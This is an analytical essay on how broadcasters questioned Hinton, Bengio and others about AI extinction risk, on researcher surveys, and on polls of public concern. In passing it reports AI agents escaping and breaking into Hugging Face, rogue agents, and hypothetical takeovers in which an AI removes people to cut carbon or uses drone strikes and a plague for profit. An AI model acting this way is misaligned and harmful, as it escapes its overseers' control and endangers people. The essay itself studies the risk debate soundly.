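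The organisers asked researchers to estimate the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average estimate was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. Across three versions of the question combined, 51 percent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

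Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is therefore close to ordinary opinion among the researchers who replied. This is partly because he tends to adjust his public figure towards other people's views. The question also includes a permanent loss of power, so the answers are a poor guide to the chance that everyone dies. LeCun, who says he doesn't worry "at all", is further from the middle, though 49 percent of those who replied also put the chance below 10 percent.

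Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Respondents had to assume, for some questions, that machines able to outperform people at every task would exist. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

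Dietterich's refusal illustrates how the replies could be biased, since people who think the subject silly may be less likely to answer. The combined average of 18.2 percent comes from 1,489 people, or 7.5 percent of those invited. Even if everyone else invited would have answered zero, the average for the whole group would be about 1.4 percent, which is far below Hinton's figure but still above the 1 percent that Bengio calls unacceptable.

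The wording of the question also affects the results. When other surveyors asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern, Portfolio reports. The results are compatible, because a person can give a disaster a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. Even in the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Gebru and Myers West could fairly cite those numbers.

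They could also cite *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Their examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large. With practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including inequality, environmental harm and the concentration of power.

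The researchers expect powerful machines later than Hinton, Bengio or Hassabis do. Their median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. It had been 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022, and it fell by 12 years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and the founders' warnings both arrived in that interval, so the dates don't show how much the researchers were responding to the machines and how much to their famous colleagues. When the organisers asked a similar-sounding question, the date by which machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. Other forecasts, including the founders', may depend as much on how the question is worded.

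The survey underrepresents people at the leading companies, who now publish less. The non-profit Palisade Research has released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 percent. Neel Nanda of DeepMind says at least 10 percent, which he calls absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of DeepMind invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

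In December 2024, 34 percent of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years, 34 percent wanted it slower and 29 percent preferred the current pace, so neither LeCun's opposition to a pause nor Bengio's support for one was unusual. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on another survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI. That may reflect the events of the summer, but the surveys differed in their questions and respondents.

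## How interviewers handled uncertainty

Few viewers will look up Hinton's forecasting record or a survey of AI researchers. They hear a scientist answer a few questions, or read a headline about one answer, so a lot depends on the interviewer. Hinton usually tells interviewers that nobody knows the odds of extinction, but how much of that doubt reached the public varied widely between interviews.

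### Asking for a number

In March 2023 Brook Silva-Braga of CBS asked Hinton what the chances were of AI "just wiping out humanity", and whether they could put a number on it. He told Hinton he could laugh the question off or not answer. Hinton put the chance "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and said it was "not inconceivable. That's all I'll say."

Hinton then turned to politics. He said sensible people would try to develop AI so that it didn't wipe anyone out, but he worried about a system that needs everybody to be sensible. Moments earlier he had been discussing Putin and autonomous weapons. In context, "not inconceivable" expresses more doubt about governments than about machines. News articles over the next few days often quoted the phrase without his joke, his refusal to say more or his comments on politics. Taken alone, it means only that the chance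 is above zero, but from the "godfather of AI" it sounds like a warning.

Silva-Braga attributed the views in several of his other questions to "some people." He asked whether those who expected general-purpose AI in five years were being silly. He also asked whether Hinton shared the concern that it could be massively dangerous because nobody knows what a much smarter system will do. "I do a bit," Hinton replied. This is a fair way to get a cautious scientist to react to something definite. But the idea comes from the interviewer, and a reporter who writes that Hinton "fears" it presents mild agreement as Hinton's own statement.

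Silva-Braga interviewed Hinton again in a programme that CBS (2025) broadcast on 26 April 2025, and this time Hinton gave a figure of 10 to 20 percent. He still had no past cases to base it on, so the joke of 2023 was arguably a more accurate description of what anybody knew. In September 2026 he told NDTV that the same range was more a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*.

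People in the industry call an estimate of this risk p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that nobody has a scientific way to calculate it, and that some speakers mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. If an interviewer asks only for a number, viewers can't tell which of these outcomes it refers to.

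NDTV's report on its interview with Hinton contrasted his 10 to 20 percent estimate with the view of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that there is a 0 percent chance of AI destroying the world by 2030. Hinton replied, correctly, that Huang has a large financial interest in selling chips. But Hinton's estimate was for catastrophic harm with no date attached, so they could both be right if the danger comes in the 2030s. Huang also has no more data to support his estimate than Hinton has, and an interviewer could fairly ask Huang how he arrived at zero.

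### How "not unreasonable" became "yes"

On 9 September 2026, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's Newsnight asked Hinton whether he believed there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had given that estimate while defending Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post had drawn more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). It was good journalism to ask a scientist outside the company about a claim that so many people had seen.

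Before giving his estimate of 10 percent, Hinton said that people had never created beings that might soon be smarter than them. Afterwards, he said that nobody really knew how to give a sensible estimate. Derbyshire repeated the figure without either reservation. Hinton said "Yes", and she replied, "Wow… oh my God."

Newsnight quoted those three lines when it posted the clip on X, and NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* reproduces the post. The post starts with her restatement, so someone who read only the text would not learn that Hinton thought the number could hardly be estimated.

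His "yes" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because he may only have been confirming that he had said those words. Viewers who heard 10 percent from Anthropic's staff and then from Hinton might also count one estimate twice, since Hinton was commenting on the staff's figure.

The Newsnight clip left out Hinton's uncertainty but didn't misrepresent his view. He had told BBC listeners in December 2024 that the risk was 10 to 20 percent, though over 30 years.

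Asking Hinton to confirm a figure he had been giving for two years also left out what was new. According to 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's, he said that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or even less. This supports the reading that he expects most of the risk to fall within the next decade. The report adds that he didn't explain why the period had shrunk so much, so it would have been better to ask him what had changed.

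Derbyshire's next questions were much better. She asked how AI could kill everyone, and Hinton said there were so many ways that it wasn't worth speculating. "Actually I do want to know that," she said, and asked for one example. Hinton then named viruses and cyber-attacks (The Poke, *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity*, 2026). She could have tested the claim that AI could kill everyone by also asking how a virus or a cyber-attack would reach everybody.

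Several viewers quoted by The Poke were reacting to Derbyshire rather than to Hinton. One wrote that it was getting real "when the anchors are breaking character". Another directed people to the 41-second mark to see her face. Her shock seems to have been sincere, and it drew attention to the subject. But she was reacting to the number, so her shock is not evidence of whether the number is right.

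Later headlines moved a little further from what Hinton said. NDTV Profit kept his double negative, but 凤凰网 wrote in its headline that a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity is not alarmism, which he doesn't say anywhere in the article.

### "Lost"

The BBC's headline for its May 2023 interview with Bengio, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*, dropped the qualification he had made in the conversation. Bengio later wrote that this was "a statement I never made", to the BBC or anyone else. He said he had told the BBC only that the situation was emotionally challenging for people in the field.

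News Sniffer, a website that records changes to news stories, kept the article's early versions, which complicate the dispute. Both the original and the version published 32 minutes later include the sentence Bengio remembers, followed by another in quotation marks: "You could say I feel lost." He then says that people have to keep going, engage, and encourage others to think with them.

If the quotation is accurate, Bengio himself used the word "lost". But people often say "you could say" when they accept someone else's description, and the article doesn't include the question that led to his answer. The words "over life's work" are the BBC's summary. Bengio explained afterwards that he was changing his mind about whether the direction of his research matched his values. This is close to what the headline suggests, but it sounds much less helpless than "lost".

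News Sniffer counted nine changes to the article. In the first, editors moved LeCun's dissent from near the end to beside Hinton's warning, where more readers would see it, but still gave it only one sentence. They did not change the headline. The fullest criticism stayed near the bottom, where Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, argued that society should deal with "very concrete harms" such as bias and predictive policing before hypothetical ones. The BBC also quoted Elon Musk as another person who had voiced concerns, although he put the chance that AI would annihilate humanity at "Close to zero but not impossible."

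Other outlets also used the BBC's headline, including Saudi Gazette, which ran the story the same day under the title *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* (2023). Its readers would not have learned from the article that Bengio rejected the headline.

The headline also shifted attention from Bengio's proposals to his feelings. He had used the interview to ask for registration, audits and ethical training, which readers could agree or disagree with in a way they could not with a feeling. A question about regret or despair gives a broadcaster a personal story and seems easier to answer than one about probability, but viewers learn very little from it about how dangerous AI is.

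CBS News handled the same subject better in November 2026. It printed its question to Bengio about how he felt about his past work and let him answer in his own words. He said he had learned a lot and should have seen the most serious risks earlier. The headline was also something he had said. But CBS began a later question by stating that AI researchers acknowledge they might be building "the equivalent of a doomsday device", a premise it should have asked about separately.

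### Questions that only needed a yes

Scott Pelley opened the *60 Minutes* interview of October 2023 with eight questions that Hinton could answer with a yes or no. Hinton said no when asked whether humanity knows what it's doing, and yes when asked whether the systems can understand and whether they are intelligent. In the transcript, CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), Pelley began three of the questions with "You believe", so Hinton's answers told viewers what he believed but not why.

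Pelley also removed a qualification. Hinton had said that people "may have things more intelligent than us". A few questions later Pelley asked whether human beings therefore "will be the second most intelligent beings on the planet", and Hinton said, "Yeah." Derbyshire did much the same three years later. Guests are partly responsible when they agree to a stronger version of their own words, but a yes-or-no question makes agreeing easy.

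Marcus complained that the interview had "way too many softballs" and that he couldn't imagine CBS interviewing a politician so gently. To make the point, he added his own questions and objections to the transcript, as if he were a third person in the room. When Hinton says that machines will become conscious in time, Marcus asks how much time, and which machines. When Hinton says that AI is already designing drugs, Marcus points out that these were only candidates and that none had yet been proven to work, which the interviewer could have brought out by asking "Which drug?"

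Pelley also caught Hinton in an apparent contradiction. Hinton said that AI systems have experiences "in the same sense as people do", and then that they probably weren't conscious yet. The two statements can be consistent, because by consciousness Hinton meant self-awareness. Pelley moved on without having him explain the difference, which viewers might have found interesting.

Marcus's angriest note is about a story that Google's chatbot wrote when CBS gave it six words, "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn". Pelley was almost speechless at the result. Marcus replied that the six words are themselves a very old story with its own Wikipedia entry, and that nobody had checked whether the chatbot's version was original. Failing to check was a serious lapse for an investigative programme. But the age of the six words doesn't prove that the chatbot copied its plot, about a wife who couldn't conceive,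 because CBS chose them.

Marcus wanted, in large part, a debate about whether chatbots understand. He says he agrees with Hinton on some of the most important points, including that there is no guarantee of safety. On the programme, he would have disagreed with Hinton about the science but not the danger. Pelley might have done just as well by asking about a recent failure, such as a chatbot's claim that Liz Cheney had been elected Speaker of the House by 220 votes to 215, when no such vote took place.

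Pelley's short questions were good when they asked for a reason. When Hinton said that nobody knows exactly how the systems work, Pelley objected that people had designed them. Hinton disagreed, saying that people had designed only the learning algorithm, which was "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". This is the clearest explanation in the programme, and Pelley got it by questioning Hinton's answer.

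Pelley's question "Why would they want to?" was even better, because LeCun and Hinton disagree most about whether machines would want to take over. Hinton didn't really answer it, and the broadcast moved on to his regrets. Asking again might have brought out the argument about subgoals that he had given PBS in May. Pelley may have done so in footage that CBS cut from the broadcast, which ran for about 13 minutes.

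CBS kept Hinton's uncertainty and gave it prominence by ending with it. He said that his main message was the "enormous uncertainty about what's gonna happen next", and then, "we just don't know." The title that the network's streaming service gave the segment, *AI “might take over” one day if it isn’t developed responsibly* (2023), was less accurate. Hinton had said "might", but the condition suggests that responsible development would be enough to prevent a takeover, and he had told Pelley that he couldn't see a path that guarantees safety. *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* (2023), from U of T News at his own university, is closer to his conclusion and much less dramatic.

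### Starting with the science

Meghna Chakrabarti, who interviewed Hinton for the American public radio station WBUR in January 2025, admitted at the start that she had done "something a little wicked" by teasing listeners about the end of humanity. She promised to come to that later in the show, but first she wanted to understand his work so that people could take his predictions more seriously.

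In the transcript of WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong*, Chakrabarti kept asking what the "strength" of a connection in the brain means until she got an answer she could picture. Hinton explained that when one neuron becomes active, it sends a "ping" to others. Each ping puts some electric charge into the neuron it reaches, and the strength of the connection is the amount of charge. When she then assumed that an artificial network consists of trillions of lines of code, Hinton corrected her, saying that the code is short and the network has trillions of connections.

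Many listeners probably shared Chakrabarti's mistaken belief that people had written the trillions of lines of code. The mistake matters to the argument about extinction because, if people had written them, an engineer could look for the lines that made a machine dangerous and delete them. Since they didn't, Hinton's "we don't know" comes from how the machines work and isn't just modesty. Chakrabarti explained more about his uncertainty by asking about neurons than she could have by asking for a percentage.

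The order has drawbacks too. A listener who switched off during the explanation of neurons would have heard only the teaser. Understanding a synapse is also no reason to take a prediction about human extinction "with much greater seriousness", since most of the steps in that prediction have nothing to do with synapses. Chakrabarti also spent time on Hinton's father, a Stalinist entomologist whose children used to say he would have liked them more if they had had six legs. Pelley had also told his viewers about the father and his beetles. These stories make Hinton likeable, which may make him more persuasive, but they have no bearing on whether he is right.

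The American comedian Jon Stewart chose the same order for his podcast in October 2025. According to the transcript in Ludditus' *One more interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he told listeners that they would get to the "it will kill us all part" but that it was important to set the scene first. A Newsnight interview is too short for this, but even one question about why nobody can inspect a network for dangerous intentions would help.

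### One expert or several

The CBS, Newsnight and WBUR conversations each featured one scientist and one journalist. David Pogue's report *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, broadcast on CBS's Sunday Morning on 27 September 2026, included more people. Besides Hinton, Pogue interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in protest and now forecasts AI's development, and Alex Turner, who had resigned from Google's AI division that summer. The dissenter was Andrew Ng, who had opposed a pause alongside LeCun in 2023.

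Pogue organised the report around plain questions, including why AI would want to wipe people out. The answers included two examples of the mechanism that Pelley had missed. Hinton described an AI that has to reduce carbon dioxide and concludes that the best way is to "get rid of people". Turner described one that has to make as much money as possible for a business and uses drone strikes and a plague to do it.

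Ng said he saw no plausible path to extinction, because such stories assume that tiny errors grow into catastrophes while nobody pays attention for a decade. He added that AI might lower the overall risk by helping defend people against dangers such as an asteroid. When he said that alarming statements are good publicity, Pogue asked why a company would want to call its own product uncontrollable. Ng answered that some businesses benefit from attention even when it comes with "some question marks".

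It was right to press Ng, but Pogue didn't press the others in the same way. He could have asked Hinton about Melanie Mitchell's objection to such scenarios in the Munk Debate, that a machine so clever would understand what people meant. He also had a better challenge for Ng in his own opening story, since OpenAI noticed its agents' behaviour six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. Six days is much less than a decade, so it wouldn't have refuted Ng, but he would have had to say how much inattention he thought was dangerous. (Pogue's account also dated the trouble to May, when OpenAI had seen early signs. The break-in was in July.)

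CBS News introduced the guests unevenly in its video description for *AI risks*. It described Kokotajlo, Hinton and Turner as talking about the risks, and Ng as talking about whether the warnings "are to be taken seriously". A viewer might conclude that the experts on the danger were all on one side. In the report itself, though, Pogue told viewers that Ng invests in AI companies and that Kokotajlo runs an organisation dedicated to predicting how AI will develop.

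Critics of journalism often worry about the opposite fault, false balance, in which two sides are presented as equal when most of the evidence or most of the experts are on one. The classic study, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004), examined 636 articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, long after most climate scientists had settled on a human contribution. In experiments by the psychologist Derek Koehler (2016), quoting one expert from each side made it harder for people to tell where experts largely agreed, even when they also saw how many experts held each view.

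Airing both sides is less misleading when experts are divided. The researchers who replied to the AI Impacts survey split almost evenly over whether the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power is at least 10 percent. Leaving out dissent, as Newsnight did in its exchange with Hinton, therefore misleads viewers more than including it. A ratio of three guests to one doesn't match that split either, though many who gave less than 10 percent would still disagree with Ng, who sees no plausible path to extinction. Koehler's result suggests that telling viewers about the spread of opinion would help only partly, because a vivid guest is easier to remember than a percentage.

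A dissenting guest can also share some of the concerns about AI. In September 2026 a CBS station in Pittsburgh interviewed a Carnegie Mellon professor who specialises in AI security. CBS News gave the interview the headline *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real," but dire warnings are misplaced*. A guest who takes loss of control seriously but doubts extinction shows viewers that these are separate questions, a distinction that a debate between a believer and a sceptic tends to obscure.

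### What admitting doubt costs

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* that telling people a figure was uncertain only slightly reduced their trust in the figure and its source. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website, and gave some people a plain figure and others the same figure with its uncertainty, either as a numerical range or in words. People noticed the uncertainty, and trust fell mostly when it was expressed in words. The experiments tested a version of a fear that editors might have, that audiences will stop trusting a scientist who keeps saying that nobody knows.

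This is good evidence that Newsnight could have included "nobody really knows" in its post without harming Hinton's credibility much. But the researchers were asking about facts, such as official statistics, for which somebody can calculate a sensible range, and nobody calculated Hinton's 10 to 20 percent. Giving a range makes his figure look more scientific than it is. If verbal doubt lowers trust a little more than a range does, that may be a reason to use it, because people should trust the figure as much as it deserves.

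### Questions that would have helped

A better interview would ask for the reasoning behind a number and for what would change it. Most of these questions could fit into a short broadcast:

- "Ten percent of what? Everyone dead, or people no longer in charge? And by when?" Hinton gives much the same range for both events, and this would make him choose.
- "Is that your own estimate, or have you adjusted it for what your colleagues think?" Hinton told METR that his own impression was above 50 percent, which Newsnight viewers never heard.
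- "Two years ago you said 30 years. What have you seen since then?" This asks for evidence and shows viewers that the forecast has moved.
- "Take me from today's chatbots to everyone being dead. Which step are you least sure of?" A forecast of this kind is only as good as its weakest step, and the speaker usually knows which one it is.
- "If governments did everything you ask, what would the chance be then?" If the answer is still 10 percent, his proposals don't help much.
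- "Who disagrees with you that you respect, and what is their best argument?" This brings in a dissenting view even when there is only one guest.
- "What could happen in the next year that would make you less worried?"

Hinton's prediction of an AI disaster like Chernobyl is the kind of claim the last question is meant to find, because it could prove wrong. Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News called her report on it *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026). A deadline, such as "by the end of 2027", would have told readers when they could check the prediction.

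Interviewers should put the same questions to people who aren't worried, because being sure that nothing will go wrong requires as much evidence as being sure that something will. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, and a reporter could ask him what an AI system would have to do to concern him. He should also say which step in Hinton's argument he thinks will fail, and whether he would bet on it if his new design took twenty years instead of five.

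## What the warnings did to public concern

At the end of September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hinton and Bengio had by then been warning broadcast audiences for more than three years, but the evidence that their warnings caused this concern is weak.

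Repeated polls can show whether and when concern rose, but not why. Experiments can show that a warning changes people's answers, but they usually measure those answers only minutes after people read the warning. The vote at the June 2023 Munk Debate shows how an audience reacted to hearing Bengio and LeCun argue face to face, but that audience was unusual.

### The same question, six times

Most surveys about AI are one-offs, as Our World in Data points out, and two surveys with different questions can't show a trend. The most useful exception comes from the polling company YouGov, which has asked Americans several times how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

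| Date of survey | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | Not stated | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The first result is from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll it repeated that November. The 2024 figure is from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which uses the same wording and probably draws on the same series. The rest are from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

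Public concern did not rise after Hinton left Google. It fell by three points between April and November 2023, while he was appearing on CNN, PBS and *60 Minutes* and hundreds of experts were signing the extinction statement. A fall of about that size could be due to chance in samples like these. Measured concern was lowest a few weeks after he won the Nobel Prize, and by April 2026 it had returned almost exactly to its April 2023 level.

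The series starts too late to rule out an early effect, though. By 3 April 2023, ChatGPT had been available for four months, the open letter calling for a pause had been published, and CBS had broadcast its first interview with Hinton nine days earlier. Those events may already have raised concern, and the later interviews may have slowed its decline.

YouGov asked Britons both before and after ChatGPT's release to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), 5 percent chose robots or AI in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022, and 17 percent about 15 months later. No other cause gained in those 15 months, but AI was still well behind nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (38 percent) and pandemics (29 percent). The share who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime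 stayed at about one in ten.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies public awareness of the danger, asks about 300 Americans at a time to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, without giving them a list. It counts those who mention AI, robots or computers. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that this share was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026.

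Concern rose only three points in the year after April 2023, when the pioneers' warnings were newest, and with groups of 300 that could easily be chance. The ten-point rise in 2026 is much less likely to be chance. The post tentatively attributes it to faster progress in AI and a summer in which rogue agents got a lot of press. According to the post, some participants don't take the question seriously, so the trend is more informative than any single figure.

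### Too many causes at once

Even where concern rose, the interviews were not the only possible cause, because newspaper readers could have become worried in 2023 without ever hearing Hinton speak. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), an analysis of the language of news articles, found that coverage became more focused on risk after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Unexplained references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" also became more frequent.

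Using AI tools may also have worried people. In 2023 YouGov found that 63 percent of Americans who often used them were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never did. Both groups were almost equally worried about nuclear weapons, so the frequent users weren't simply more anxious in general. But they may also have followed AI news more closely and so heard more of the warnings.

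Events overlapped just as much in September 2026. Within eight days, Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Hinton appeared on Newsnight, Amodei called for a slowdown and Bengio told AFP that humanity was losing control, all while the public was still learning about the Hugging Face break-in. On 10 September, the day after the Newsnight interview, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect" (YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026)). To measure the interview's effect, YouGov would also have needed to ask the same people, or a matching sample, just before Hinton spoke.

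Two polls that repeated a question found little change in general attitudes to AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 Americans that ended on 20 September, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). This was the highest share since the series began in March, but a three-point change in a sample of that size could be due to chance. In Quinnipiac's survey, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Neither question mentions extinction, so concern about extinction could have risen more.

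Concern rose among American liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups had access to the same interviews, so hearing a warning can't be enough on its own to raise concern. Politicians may have made the difference, since Trump dismissed the warnings as hoaxes and Senator Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Liberals may also trust scientists more, in which case Hinton and Bengio could have persuaded them without changing conservatives' views.

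The split is less clear in other polls. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans' views of AI did not closely follow age or party in a survey of 2,051 adults taken from 16 to 18 September.

Worry is also widespread in countries where fewer people watch American or British television. The research firm Public First polled more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States for Politico that month. In every country, between 55 and 65 percent thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, УНІАН reports. Foreign outlets translate what Hinton says, so he may have influenced opinion abroad, but the spread of ChatGPT could also explain the worry.

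Almost one in four Britons told the polling firm Opinium in September that they had stopped using AI or cut down because of warnings about it, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had only cut down. People are poor judges of why they change their habits, and it is easy to agree with a reason that the question supplies. LBC's examples of these warnings came from Hubinger of Anthropic and King Charles, not from any of the four pioneers.

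### What a few headlines do

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from other causes because researchers decide at random who sees it. The most careful experiment on extinction warnings is in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It tested the objection, raised by critics such as Gebru, that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms.

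Researchers ran three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in the writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome.

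Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An average increase of 0.25 would result if one person in four moved up by one point and the others didn't move. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, about half as large in proportion to the scale, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many tests would normally appear significant by chance even if nothing had any effect.

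The evidence that warnings distract people from present harms was weak. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment found a small change in the other direction, indistinguishable from zero. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than extinction, whatever they had read.

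This is good evidence that individuals can worry about two things at once, but it is weaker evidence about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. It concludes that Hoes and Gilardi leave open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A regulator with a limited number of inspectors may have to take some off one problem to work on another.

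The experiments are also weak evidence of how Hinton's television interviews affected viewers. Participants answered straight after reading, so it is unknown whether the increase lasted a week. The headlines didn't show a famous scientist speaking against his own work, which is what makes his interviews distinctive. Hearing him might persuade people more than reading five headlines did. By 2024 many participants had probably already come across the idea of extinction by AI, so the headlines may have had less effect than the same idea had a year earlier.

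In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed Americans and Dutch people real articles and videos about AI and extinction, and had them answer the same question on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after. This measures each person's change directly, but people asked the same thing twice within minutes can guess that the researchers hope for a different answer.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, argue that extinction warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation. They think people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They say concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

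### Three points in Toronto

Before the Munk Debate, about two thirds of the audience agreed that AI poses an existential threat. LeCun and Mitchell gained three percentage points, but a clear majority still agreed afterward. Global Nerdy reports a gain of four points, and rounding might explain the difference.

The audience votes give only the net change in opinion, so they can't show that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, as Munk Debates (2023) describes the result. The swing would be three points if 3 percent moved to LeCun's side and nobody moved to Bengio's, or if 20 percent moved to LeCun's side and 17 percent to Bengio's. In the second case, the debate would have changed the minds of more than a third of the audience. Only a record of how each person voted both times could distinguish the two cases.

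The audience was also a poor sample of the public. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes a sold-out event at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, so the voters had bought tickets to hear about AI and existential threat. Many would already have read about the subject and formed a view, and they were more worried than most people before the debate began. Hinton had also taught in Toronto for decades. Because the side that gains the most votes wins, some people in such an audience may vote tactically, opposing their own side at first so that they can switch to it later.

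Four people spoke, so even an accurate count couldn't show how much LeCun and Mitchell each affected the vote, although they gave different reasons for doubt. At most, the vote is evidence that an interested audience can hear Bengio and LeCun at length and remain about as divided as before.

### Concern is not a priority

Someone who accepts Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe would answer different polls differently. She would tell Quinnipiac that she was concerned, and on the scale Politico's pollster offered Americans, she would probably choose a "moderate" risk. In the Politico poll, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, a total of 63 percent, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). But if someone asked her whether extinction was likely, she would say no. When the magazine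 The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters a similar question in early June 2026, 27 percent said it was likely. The range from 27 to 73 percent therefore needn't reflect much disagreement or much change over the summer.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 6 percent of the same voters put AI among their two most important issues. Of all voters, 27 percent thought extinction likely, but 25 percent thought so and left AI out of their top two, so only about 2 percent both expected extinction and gave AI priority. The title goes further than these figures support, since a voter may care about extinction but think that it is far off or that no candidate would do anything about it. Still, it is hard to believe that most of the 27 percent meant "likely" as they would mean it about a fire in their own house.

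AI may be moving up the public's list of concerns. In January, before the Hugging Face break-in, Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people and ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, but AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

Support for regulating AI is much broader than fear of extinction. In YouGov's survey of April 2026, 75 percent of Americans wanted AI more regulated, while 45 percent were concerned about it ending the human race, so at least 30 percent wanted more regulation without being concerned about extinction. Americans had other reasons to want it. Sixty-three percent were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 45 percent about job losses, compared with 18 percent about extinction.

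The public also doesn't share Hinton's emphasis on takeover. In Quinnipiac's September survey, taken after AI agents had escaped that summer, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous agents doing it. Hinton may have contributed to the latter concern.
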